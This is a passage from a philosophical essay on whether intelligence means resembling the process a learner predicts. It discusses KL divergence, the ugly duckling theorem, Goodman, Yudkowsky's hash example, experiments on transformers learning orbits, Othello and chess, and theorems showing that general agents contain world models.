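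Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of intelligence doesn't require goals to be chosen by human interest, and they call it anthropocentric to insist on the tasks and environments that people favour. Humans would be helpless in the deep sea and can't detect electric fields in water. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that general intelligence is always relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest", and they think it hopeless to look for an unbiased list. In practice, then, a person has to choose the range. That person could choose the problems that sharks face, however, and some comparisons would come out the same on almost any choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so chess programs are in much the same position as Animal C.

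In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo makes intelligence depend less on the observer's interests. He thinks a scientific notion of intelligence mustn't favour any species in advance, because biologists and AI researchers would then judge everything by a standard that has little to do with the needs of what they study. He calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, appropriate in a variety of circumstances, flexible when these change, responsive to past experience, and directed at goals that the system itself plausibly has.

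Desmond and Haslam use the California ground squirrel to argue against the idea of animal intelligence. The squirrels rub themselves with chewed rattlesnake skin, which hides their scent, and they freeze in front of cars. People find the first habit clever and the second stupid. Desmond and Haslam reply that both are rigid habits which usually keep squirrels alive, and that whether they seem intelligent depends on the observer. By Coelho Mollo's standard, observers can test this. If the squirrels go on doing the same thing when it no longer helps, neither habit is good evidence of intelligence.

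It can be hard to tell what an animal's goals are. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues gave pairs of gibbons a handle that released five blueberries some distance away, so one gibbon could let the other do the work and wait where the berries would fall. They expected gibbons to take advantage of this if they were as competitive as other apes. But in 287 trials in which a gibbon released the berries, its partner was waiting in the right place only 52 times. The partners did badly if success is measured in berries, but the researchers suggest that tolerance between the animals, which live in close pairs, may matter as much as food. Researchers can be wrong about what the gibbons wanted, and therefore about whether they failed.

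Coelho Mollo's proposal still requires some human judgement, since "often enough" has no exact meaning. He would set the threshold wherever it is most useful for research. This makes the boundary vague, but it doesn't make similarity to humans a criterion for intelligence.

### Prediction and benefit

To compare humans and machines fairly, Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Both are necessary. A weather forecasting system predicts but gains nothing, so by this definition it isn't intelligent. Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the oil presses cheaply and rents them out when everybody needs one. Chen counts the second person as more intelligent, although their predictions are equally good.

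The definition doesn't mention humans, and Chen suggests that it may apply to animals but leaves this for later work. Chen's account of what counts as a benefit, though, depends on human opinion. An observer who believes that licking a wound helps it heal will call an animal's licking intelligent, while one who believes that it causes infection won't. Chen accepts this as part of the ordinary concept. But whether licking helps is a factual question, so if two observers disagree about it, at least one is mistaken. Chen could have said that intelligence depends on the actual benefit and that observers sometimes misjudge it.

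Chen also faults definitions that count viruses, bacteria and plants as intelligent, because that would be counterintuitive. This argument relies on how people use the word. That may be reasonable, since a definition that ignored usage altogether would be about something else, but it lets human habits decide some cases in advance. Chen's claim that current AI agents can't count as intelligent is also doubtful. It rests partly on the idea that they only react to what they are given, which is hard to reconcile with models that work out the rules of ARC's unfamiliar games by experiment.

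Human interests are most obvious in the test Chen proposes. A laundry robot and a person each decide when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in. Researchers control the weather, ask for predictions and measure how wet the clothes are. Dry clothes benefit whoever will wear them, but they benefit the robot only if we treat its owner's goal as its own, so people have chosen both the goal and the environment.

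Chen wants to compare robots with people, but the definition would permit other tests. Researchers could test a nutcracker on a goal of its own by varying where the snow lies and counting how many seeds the bird recovers before spring. To do well, the bird would need a memory that corresponds to where the seeds are, whether or not that memory works anything like a human's.

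## Intelligence as similarity to the process being modelled

The fifth step of the argument is that a bias suits a domain to the extent that the learner resembles the process that generates the domain's data. This is different from resembling a human. A nutcracker's memory, for example, has to match a mountainside. "Resembles" is vague, but we can make it exact for prediction.

### Excess log loss

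Suppose a process p produces outcomes with certain probabilities, and a predictor q gives each outcome a probability before it happens. Log loss, the penalty that Ebtekar and colleagues use to compare learners, is −log₂ q(x) bits when the outcome is x. Even a predictor that knows the true probabilities pays something on average if chance plays a part. What any other predictor pays on top of that is

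−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) − (−Σ p(x) log₂ p(x))

= Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

The second line is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if q gives every outcome the same probability as p, and positive otherwise. So a predictor does as well as possible exactly when its probabilities match those of the process, and any mismatch increases its expected loss, measured in bits.

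For example, take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

| Chance of heads according to the predictor | Expected excess loss per toss, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.21 |

A predictor that says 100% has an infinite loss the first time the coin lands tails.

The divergence can change when the process and the predictor swap places, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If the coin is fair and the predictor predicts 90%, the excess is 0.74 bits, not 0.53. Ordinary similarity can be asymmetric too. Ng (2025), in *Similarity Field Theory*, points out that people agree more readily that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. Ng therefore doesn't require similarity to be symmetric, and lists this divergence among the measures that machine learning already uses.

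The calculation also works for weather, music or text, where the probability of the next outcome depends on what came before. The excess for a whole sequence is the sum of the excesses at each point. Since a learner's prior gives a probability to every sequence, the divergence measures how well the prior fits a process before the learner sees any data. The fifth step is strongest here, because when two learners face the same process, the one with the smaller divergence always has the lower expected loss.

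### Same predictions, different mechanisms

The formula contains only probabilities, so it doesn't matter how the process or the predictor produces them. A card with "90%" written on it matches the coin perfectly, although it shares no mechanism with the coin.

An exact duplicate of the coin, on the other hand, can be a poor guide. Suppose we toss the duplicate and bet that the original will land the same way. We win if both land heads, which happens 81% of the time, or if both land tails, which happens 1% of the time. We therefore win 82% of our bets, while someone who always bets on heads wins 90%. The duplicate becomes useful if we toss it a thousand times and count the heads, but then we are using the count to make the prediction.

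So the fifth step can mean that a good predictor gives nearly the right probabilities, or that it works in the same way as the process, with parts that correspond to parts of the process. The identity proves the first claim but does not support the second, which needs experiments on whether predictors come to share a mechanism with the processes they predict.

### Two definitions based on examples

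Two published definitions of intelligence are close to the fifth step. One is called Algorithmic Common Intelligence, or ACI. It defines intelligence as doing the same thing in new situations as in examples of doing the right thing. The model is a common-law court, which decides a new case mainly by following precedents. If A is a record of examples and B is a possible continuation, the definition states that

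probability that B is right = probability that B follows A

and Solomonoff's method supplies the probability on the right. For a living creature, the examples include the history of its ancestors, all of whom did well enough to leave descendants.

In ACI, an agent has to match whatever process produced the right actions, but it is hard to say which actions were right. A creature's ancestors did many things that made no difference to their survival, and some foolish things that they happened to survive. If everything they did counts as right, a perfect learner will repeat the foolish actions too. If only some of it counts, something other than the record has to determine which actions were right. Solomonoff's method also requires choosing a reference machine.

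The other definition, based on analogy, comes from *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025), which led to the theory of similarity fields. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. The resemblance between examples can be very abstract, so an intelligent system given a horse as an example of a way to transport people might produce a car.

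To measure this, Ng uses a set of judges or tests, called distinguishers, that give each item a score between 0 and 1. A system passes if every distinguisher's average score for its products is within a chosen limit of the average for the originals. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and one critic gives an average of 0.90 to a studio's drawings and 0.85 to a machine's imitations, while another gives 0.90 and 0.70. The machine fails because the second critic's averages differ by 0.20. If the concept is human conversation and the distinguishers are human judges, this becomes the Turing Test.

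Ng accepts that intelligence in this sense is specific to a concept. In an experiment the paper cites, pigeons learned in 15 to 30 days to classify images of breast tissue as cancerous or healthy with up to 95% accuracy. By this definition they were intelligent about such images, though they can't write a program. A language model that can no longer learn still counts as intelligent if its answers are right, as does a system that relies on memorisation. A species also expresses intelligence in this sense by producing offspring.

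Even more oddly, a photocopier that returns the pictures we put into it gets a perfect score for any concept, because the formula doesn't require the products to differ from the originals. ACI avoids this because it concerns what an agent does in new situations. Similarity to examples seems relevant to intelligence only when the test differs somewhat from the examples.

### A sign that reads "heads"

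A painted sign that reads "heads" correctly predicts every toss of a two-headed coin. Its divergence from the process is zero, but nobody would call it intelligent.

Requiring a process that is harder to predict than this one doesn't help by itself. The tosses of a fair coin are as unpredictable as two outcomes can be, and a sign that reads "50%" matches their probabilities perfectly. Requiring a pattern that is hard to find isn't enough either. The digits of π look random, and a short program can produce all of them, but mathematicians deserve the credit for finding the method.

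One could also reply that the sign is intelligent about two-headed coins and nothing else. This is consistent, and it fits Ng's view that intelligence is local to a concept. But it has the same problem as pluralism, because the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes one thing from another.

A bias towards "heads" does suit a domain of two-headed coins, so the objection doesn't refute the fifth step. The problem comes from combining that step with the third, which says that a learner is intelligent if its bias suits some domain. Every predictor matches some process, the one with the same probabilities as its predictions, so every predictor would count as intelligent unless the definition limits which domains count. The fourth step limits them to problems that matter to humans, but the definition could instead require that the domain contain many different processes, regardless of who cares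 about them.

### Three birds and eight properties

Two things can be alike in one respect and different in another, so one may object that similarity has no meaning until someone chooses which respects count. The ugly duckling theorem is a mathematical form of this objection.

Suppose there are two white swans and a grey duckling, and one of the swans hatched first. A property picks out a set of birds, and three birds form 2³ = 8 sets, counting the empty one. Any two of the birds are both in exactly two of these sets, the set of just those two and the set of all three.

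| Pair | Sets that contain both |
|---|---|
| The two swans | "White" and "all three birds" |
| The later swan and the duckling | "Hatched later" and "all three birds" |
| The first swan and the duckling | "White if first, grey if later" and "all three birds" |

Every pair of birds shares exactly two sets. If we count all properties equally, a swan is no more similar to the other swan than to the duckling. In general, any two of n things share 2^(n−2) sets, so with ten birds each pair shares 256.

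We can't dismiss "white if first, grey if later" as a mere combination of simpler properties, because which properties are simpler depends on the language. If a language had a single word for it, such as "matched", its speakers would have to define our word "white" as "matched if first, unmatched if later", and white would look contrived to them. Similarly, the word "grue" applies to green things that people examine before a certain date and to blue things that they don't. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the rest. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proves a general theorem that covers both grue and his own discovery, the ugly duckling.

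We can restore the difference between the birds by giving some properties more weight. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes weighting each set by the length of a program that generates it, so that simpler properties count for more. If "white" takes two bits, "hatched later" three and "matched" six, and each extra bit halves the weight, then the two swans have a similarity of 1/4, the later swan and the duckling 1/8, and the first swan and the duckling 1/64, leaving out the set of all three birds, which every pair shares. This agrees with common sense. In a programming language with a short command for "matched", however, the first swan and the duckling might be the most similar pair, so the choice of properties has been replaced by a choice of reference machine.

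### Goodman's objections

*Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020) calls similarity an impostor that claims powers it doesn't have. It is the French version of an essay that Philosophie.ch dates to 1970. Two of Goodman's seven complaints bear on the fifth step.

Goodman argues that similarity can't justify predictions. He is quite certain that the future will resemble the past, but he doesn't know in what way. If some measurements lie on a straight line, any next point has something in common with them because some curve passes through them all, just as some rule produces 2, 4, 6 followed by any number. Goodman suggests that our habits of prediction determine what we regard as similar, rather than the other way round.

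The divergence has the same limit. We can calculate it only if we know the probabilities of the process, and a learner that knew them would have nothing left to learn. The fifth step can therefore describe a good predictor, but a learner can't use it to work out what to predict.

Goodman's other complaint is that "similar" becomes superfluous once we say how two things are similar. To say that two things are similar in being red is just to say that both are red. Likewise, to say that a predictor resembles a process in its probabilities is just to say that it gives the right probabilities, so this resemblance can't explain why the predictor succeeds. A similar mechanism might explain it, but the identity doesn't show that the predictor and the process have similar mechanisms.

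Naming the respects in which things are similar isn't always enough, because we may also have to decide how much each one matters. Goodman's example is bags at an airport. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about their destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

Similarity can be relative to a purpose and still have a definite value once the purpose is fixed. The psychologist Amos Tversky, for example, proposed in 1977 that we judge similarity by adding up the features two things share and subtracting those that only one of them has, with weights that depend on the situation.

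The divergence also avoids part of the problem raised by the ugly duckling theorem, because it doesn't change when we redescribe the same outcomes. Describing birds as "matched" and "first" instead of "white" and "first" sorts them into the same four kinds, and a predictor gives each kind the same probability under either description. But the divergence does depend on what we choose to record. If it rains on 90% of days and is windy on 80%, independently, one forecaster might always give the right chance of rain but say 50% for wind, while another gives the right chance of wind but says 50% for rain. When we record both, the first has an excess of 0.28 bits a day and the second 0.53. For a sailor who records only the wind, the second forecaster is perfect and the first is worse, so the ranking depends on a choice of record that no fact about the weather settles.

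### When predicting is harder than producing

Yudkowsky argues that a system trained to predict human writing could become more intelligent than the writers, though one might expect otherwise if a good predictor resembles its target. In his view, GPT models, which learn by giving a probability to each next piece of text, are predictors rather than imitators, and predicting a thing can be harder than producing it.

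His clearest example uses a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a code called a hash. Computing the hash is quick, but the only known practical way to recover the text from a good hash is to try candidates one by one. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from, a random string of 40 bits. To write an entry, the author picks a string, computes its hash once, and puts the hash first. A reader who has seen only the hash has 2^40 candidates to try, about a trillion.

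If no two strings have the same hash, the hash determines the string, so a perfect predictor would have no loss. A predictor that can't recover the string from the hash has to spread its probability over all the candidates, and has a loss of 40 bits. To avoid this, it might have to compute a trillion hashes where the author computed one. Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a predictor has to anticipate what happened in an experiment, which the scientists only had to report. It also has to anticipate the mistakes people make in their writing, which they don't foresee themselves.

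None of this contradicts the identity, since a predictor that always found the right string would still match the process exactly. But it would find the string by searching through candidates, which the author never did. The example therefore counts against the claims that a good predictor must work like its target and that a predictor could learn only human-level abilities from human text.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't tell us how capable any real predictor is. Critics have pointed out that a task can be extremely hard to do perfectly but very easy to do badly. Suppose you play rock, paper, scissors and see your opponent's move beforehand, but in a code that nobody can break. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but winning a third of the time takes no skill. Also, when a predictor has limited computing power, the way to anticipate a person's systematic mistakes that takes the least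 computation may be to go through the same steps as the person.

The average loss can hide the ability that Yudkowsky's example is about. If one word in a million comes from a list of hashes, and failing to predict it adds 40 bits to the loss, the failure raises the average by only 0.00004 bits per word. Similarity to the process weights each ability according to the data, and those weights may differ from the ones people would choose. In a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", most of us would test a predictor on the name of the country, but the loss counts every word, including "rainy".

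The example also shows that the two definitions based on examples differ. A program that picks a random string, computes its hash and prints the hash followed by the string can produce entries that no distinguisher could tell from the real ones, so by Ng's definition it is perfectly intelligent about such lists. A definition based on prediction would require it to find the string for a hash somebody else has written, which it can't do.

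### Forecasts and umbrellas

Acting well takes more than a good forecast. Chen points out that under a purely predictive definition, two people who both foresee rain are equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella.

A predictor can also be closer to the truth and still make a worse decision. Suppose the chance of rain is 25%, and an umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance is above 20%. One person thinks the chance is 19% and leaves the umbrella at home, while another thinks it is 60% and takes it. The first person's forecast is much better, with an excess loss of about 0.016 bits compared with about 0.36 for the second, but it leads to the wrong decision.

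The defender of similarity can answer that this depends on an unlucky threshold. A belief in 19% leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between 19% and 25%, and a belief in 60% only when it lies between 25% and 60%. If the thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the first person would decide wrongly in 6% of cases and the second in 35%. Someone who makes many different decisions will usually benefit from being closer to the truth. But deciding whether to take the umbrella also requires a threshold, which accurate probabilities don't determine.

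Some theorists try to derive goals from prediction itself. An agent can reduce its errors by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its beliefs. Chen illustrates this with a comedian who wants to slip at the perfect moment. On this view, he acts to bring about the fall he has predicted rather than to pursue a complicated reward.

The usual objection is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprises could sit in a dark, quiet room until it starved. According to ACI, we leave such places because we predict that leaving is the right thing to do. We base this prediction on countless inherited examples of leaving and none of staying, since those who stayed left no descendants.

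This may well describe how animals acquired their goals, but it doesn't show that they can do without goals. Survival has selected the examples in ACI from everything that has happened to living things, and a different selection would produce a different agent from the same world. Similarly, in the umbrella case, a person who enjoys walking in the rain can have the same forecast as everyone else and be right to leave the umbrella behind.

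### Breadth and speed of learning

How well a predictor fits one process doesn't show whether it is a learner or a painted sign, so the table compares several predictors on several coins. It gives each predictor's expected loss over 100 tosses, in bits above the minimum. The third predictor starts with equal probability on the coin landing heads 90% of the time and 10% of the time, and the fourth uses Laplace's rule.

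| Predictor | Coin that lands heads 90% of the time | Fair coin | Coin that lands heads 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0 | 74 | 254 |
| Always says 50% | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| Considers only 90% and 10% | 1 | 62 | 1 |
| Laplace's rule | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the first two predictors matches one coin perfectly and does badly on the others. Laplace's rule matches none perfectly but comes close on all three. On the coin that usually lands heads, its excess falls from 0.53 bits on the first toss to 0.30 on the second and is below 0.01 by the hundredth. A card that always gives heads an 80% chance starts much closer to this coin, with an excess of 0.05 bits a toss, but over 100 tosses it loses 5.3 bits, which is more than Laplace's rule loses.

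The divergence can therefore help to measure intelligence if we consider both how low it stays across many processes and how quickly it falls. Ng allows for something like this by distinguishing the range of concepts a system can handle at one time from its ability to move on to new ones, and regards Chollet's measure of learning efficiency as a measure of that ability.

One could try to save the fifth step by treating the whole domain as a single process. If someone picks a coin's chance of heads at random, with all values equally likely, and then tosses the coin repeatedly, Laplace's rule matches the entire procedure exactly, so no predictor can have a lower expected loss on it. In this sense a broad learner resembles its domain, even though it doesn't initially resemble any one coin.

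The result still depends on how often each process occurs. If every coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, the third predictor in the table beats Laplace's rule, and its expected extra loss never exceeds one bit in total, however many tosses there are. It does much worse than Laplace's rule when fair coins are common. Neither learner can count as better until we specify which coins are in the domain.

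## Whether good predictors resemble what they predict: orbits, chess and a theorem

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position because he knew that it moves in an ellipse around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts give nearly the same predictions, but only Newton's describes what makes the planet move. The formula for excess log loss can't show whether a good predictor will resemble Kepler's account or Newton's, so we have to look at what trained networks do.

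### A network that learned planetary paths

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planets' next positions from their past positions, as Kepler did. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions once a week or once every six months.

On solar systems it hadn't seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its mean squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that a planet stays where it is. For positions a hundred steps ahead, it was roughly 1,000 times smaller.

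Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics. This is hard to determine by looking inside a large network, so they examined its inductive bias by seeing how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should favour functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities that make up the state of a solar system.

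They call their method an inductive bias probe, and it is easiest to follow in a toy problem they also used. A counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares, and each move takes it left or right or leaves it in place. The state is the square the counter is on. The probe has four steps.

1. Train a network to predict the next move in many such sequences.
2. Toss a coin for each square to give it the label 0 or 1, and label a hundred sequences according to the square on which they end.
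3. Train the network a little further on these labels, then have it label other sequences.
4. Repeat this a hundred times from the same trained network, with new coin tosses each time, and compare the results.

The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second square, so a network that keeps track of the square will always give them the same label. Sequences that end on different squares will get different labels about half the time. Vafa and colleagues score both abilities on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. The transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same label to sequences that end on the same square and 0.68 for telling different squares apart. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet each network's top prediction for the next move was always legal.

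For the orbits, the new tasks were simple formulas applied to the state. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an ideal learner that could see the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is proportionally harder to move, so they gave the network the true force at two points on every test path. They then took five samples of its predictions and used a program to search for a formula that fitted each sample. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

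| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same search to a simple learner with access to the true state, they found Newton's law every time.

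The experiment shows that learning to predict paths very accurately didn't give the network a notion of force that it could apply to a new task. Newton's law is a very short formula, but neural networks' preference for simple patterns evidently wasn't enough to lead this one to it. The experiment doesn't show that the network contains five laws of gravity. All five samples came from one network after the same further training, and if its predictions on the new task were simply poor, a search among short formulas could easily return a different bad summary each time.

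Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training text.

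### Knowing enough of the board

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on records of 20 million games, and each network's top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time. But in the probe, the transformer scored only 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an identical transformer that started the probe from random weights scored 0.84.

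They then trained a network to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered just "enough of" the board to work out which moves were legal. Naming a legal move doesn't require distinguishing between two boards that allow the same moves.

Practice at predicting moves still helped a great deal with at least one other question about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained the move-predicting transformer to say which colour had more tiles, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. The network resembled the game only in part, and most closely in the respects that mattered for predicting moves.

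### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers, Lemos and others, had built Newton's laws of motion into it. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for weaker biases that would have the same effect.

They traced one problem to the way the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own set of random numbers. At the start of training, nothing told the network that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501 and far from interval 12. Training only partly repaired this, and a circular orbit still looked like a fuzzy cloud on the network's internal map. Without a good map, the network couldn't work out the planet's distance from the sun, and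 so couldn't work out the force. (It might have stored a better map in some form that their test missed, since they looked only for simple weighted sums.)

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but then small errors build up, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted orbits better than networks that used intervals.

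The network still didn't represent the force precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions it could see. Newton's mechanics needs only two. If there were no force, a planet would move as far in the next interval as it did in the last one. The sun's pull adds a correction, so when the interval is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (length of interval)²

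Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits. They then scored how well a weighted sum of each network's internal numbers could reproduce the force, or the dimensions of the ellipse, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Past positions the network can see | Match with the force | Match with the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The researchers conclude that the network with a short memory computes forces, like Newton, while the one with a long memory fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues the curve, like Kepler.

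The network with the long memory predicted better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. This is evidence against the view that a good predictor must work the same way as the process it predicts. Anyone who kept the most accurate network would have ended up with ellipses. Liu and colleagues tried a limit of two because they already knew Newton's laws, so some of the resemblance came from their own knowledge.

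Two positions were also enough only because every sun in their data pulled equally hard. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the suns had different masses, so a network would have needed at least one more position to calculate the strength of the pull.

Liu and colleagues suspect that a network with the right mechanism would predict more accurately in situations unlike those in its training, but they didn't test this. Their suspicion is plausible, because when a passing star adds its own pull, Newton's law still works but Kepler's ellipse no longer fits the planet's path. If so, a shared mechanism matters less for predicting familiar cases than for predicting a wider range of cases.

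### Stronger chess from weaker players

A learner can sometimes outperform the people it learned from by matching them less closely. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300, and a third on players rated up to 1500. The networks were given only the moves and results, not the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. Chess programs were already far stronger than these players, so the experiment was interesting only for how the networks compared with the people they imitated.

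Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three levels. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The one trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best players in its training data.

The two successes depended on a low temperature. Temperature controls how a network chooses among candidate moves. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move with the probability it predicts for a player. Lower temperatures favour the more probable moves, and near zero the network almost always plays the most probable one.

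An example adapted from one of Zhang and colleagues' proofs shows why this helps. Suppose three players each always find the best move in a different third of all positions, and pick at random from ten moves in the rest. Each plays the best move 40% of the time. A network that predicts their combined games perfectly gives the best move a 40% probability in every position, and each of the nine others about 6.7%. A temperature of 1/2 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, while a temperature of 1/4 uses their fourth powers.

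| Temperature | How often the network plays the best move | Excess log loss as a prediction of the players, in bits per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 80% | 0.55 |
| 1/4 | 99% | 3.34 |

The network plays better as its probabilities move further from those of the players. A low temperature works like a majority vote, which cancels out mistakes that differ from player to player but can't correct mistakes that most players share. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, a network at a temperature near zero will fall into it every time.

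At a temperature of 1, even a perfect imitator can't beat the best of the players it imitates. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which all the players contribute equally to the data, so the imitator's expected result is the average of theirs. In games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 made it choose the move Stockfish rated best more often, 30% of the time instead of 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Choosing the most probable move may help most where a single blunder can decide the game.

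Zhang and colleagues think the third network didn't outperform the players it learned from because those players' mistakes were too similar. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but a player rated 1500 may not resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. In common positions, moves did vary less in the data that included stronger players. But with only three data sets, this is weak evidence that the lack of variety caused the failure.

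These results make the fifth step hard to defend if the modelled process is the players, since the network played best when it matched them badly. One could reply that the process is chess itself, and that lowering the temperature brings the network closer to perfect play. But this assumes the goal of winning, which a record of moves doesn't supply. If the goal were to give beginners a realistic opponent, a temperature of 1 would be better.

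The experiment also doesn't show that a network trained by imitation can find solutions no human expert could devise. Zhang and colleagues write that they have evidence only for the removal of errors.

### Good regulators

Some theorists have tried to prove that a system has to resemble its surroundings to succeed in them. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for the temperature of a room.

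*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof shows much less than this. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby interpret this set of responses as a model. But the response could be the same in every state. For example, a lid keeps rain out of a barrel in any weather, so we couldn't learn anything about the weather by studying the lid.

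### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a more informative theorem about agents that can achieve many different goals. It answers an old argument by Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On his view, an agent could act intelligently just by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world at all. The theorem makes these assumptions:

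- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- Each action in each state leads to the various possible next states with fixed probabilities. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.
- A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series. The number of steps in the longest series is the depth of the goal.
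- The agent always acts in the same way given the same history and goal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof gives a way to work out the probabilities from what the agent does. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and we want to discover this figure by watching a robot. We give the robot a goal that requires it to press either a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result.

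If r is 6, the chance that the door opens at most six times is 35%, so the robot should press blue. If r is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it should press red. We repeat the question for each value of r and see where the robot switches. A switch from blue at 6 to red at 7 means the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time, and more pushes would narrow this range. Even an imperfect robot will press the right button for every value of r, as long as it always achieves more than 62% of the best possible chance of success.

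By asking similar questions about every action in every state, we can build a simulator of the whole environment without looking inside the robot. If p is the true probability of some transition, the error in our estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit when p is 1/2.

| Depth of the goals | Agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance | Agent achieves at least 10% of the best possible chance |
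|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, because an estimate of a probability of 1/2 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But even a very unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

By contrast, a robot that only cares about opening a door on its next move has to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't narrow down any individual probability from the behaviour of an agent that only cares about the next step, even if it behaves perfectly.

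An agent can also be ignorant of rare events. If a machine breaks down once in a thousand uses, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible chance of success at depth 101 could be wrong about the probability of a breakdown by up to 0.0047, almost five times the true value.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. Even so, the models the researchers extracted from the agents' choices became more accurate on average as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

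*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can see only in part and to agents that act partly at random. It shows that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising, though the guarantee for agents that randomise is weaker and holds only if they achieve more than half of the best possible chance of success.

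### What it means to contain a model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term "world model" for many things, including programs that generate video, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be regarded as containing a model implicitly. The theorem concerns a model in this last sense. A huge table that listed a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and we could recover the environment's probabilities from it, although looking up an entry doesn't resemble an event in the environment, such as a door opening. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan.

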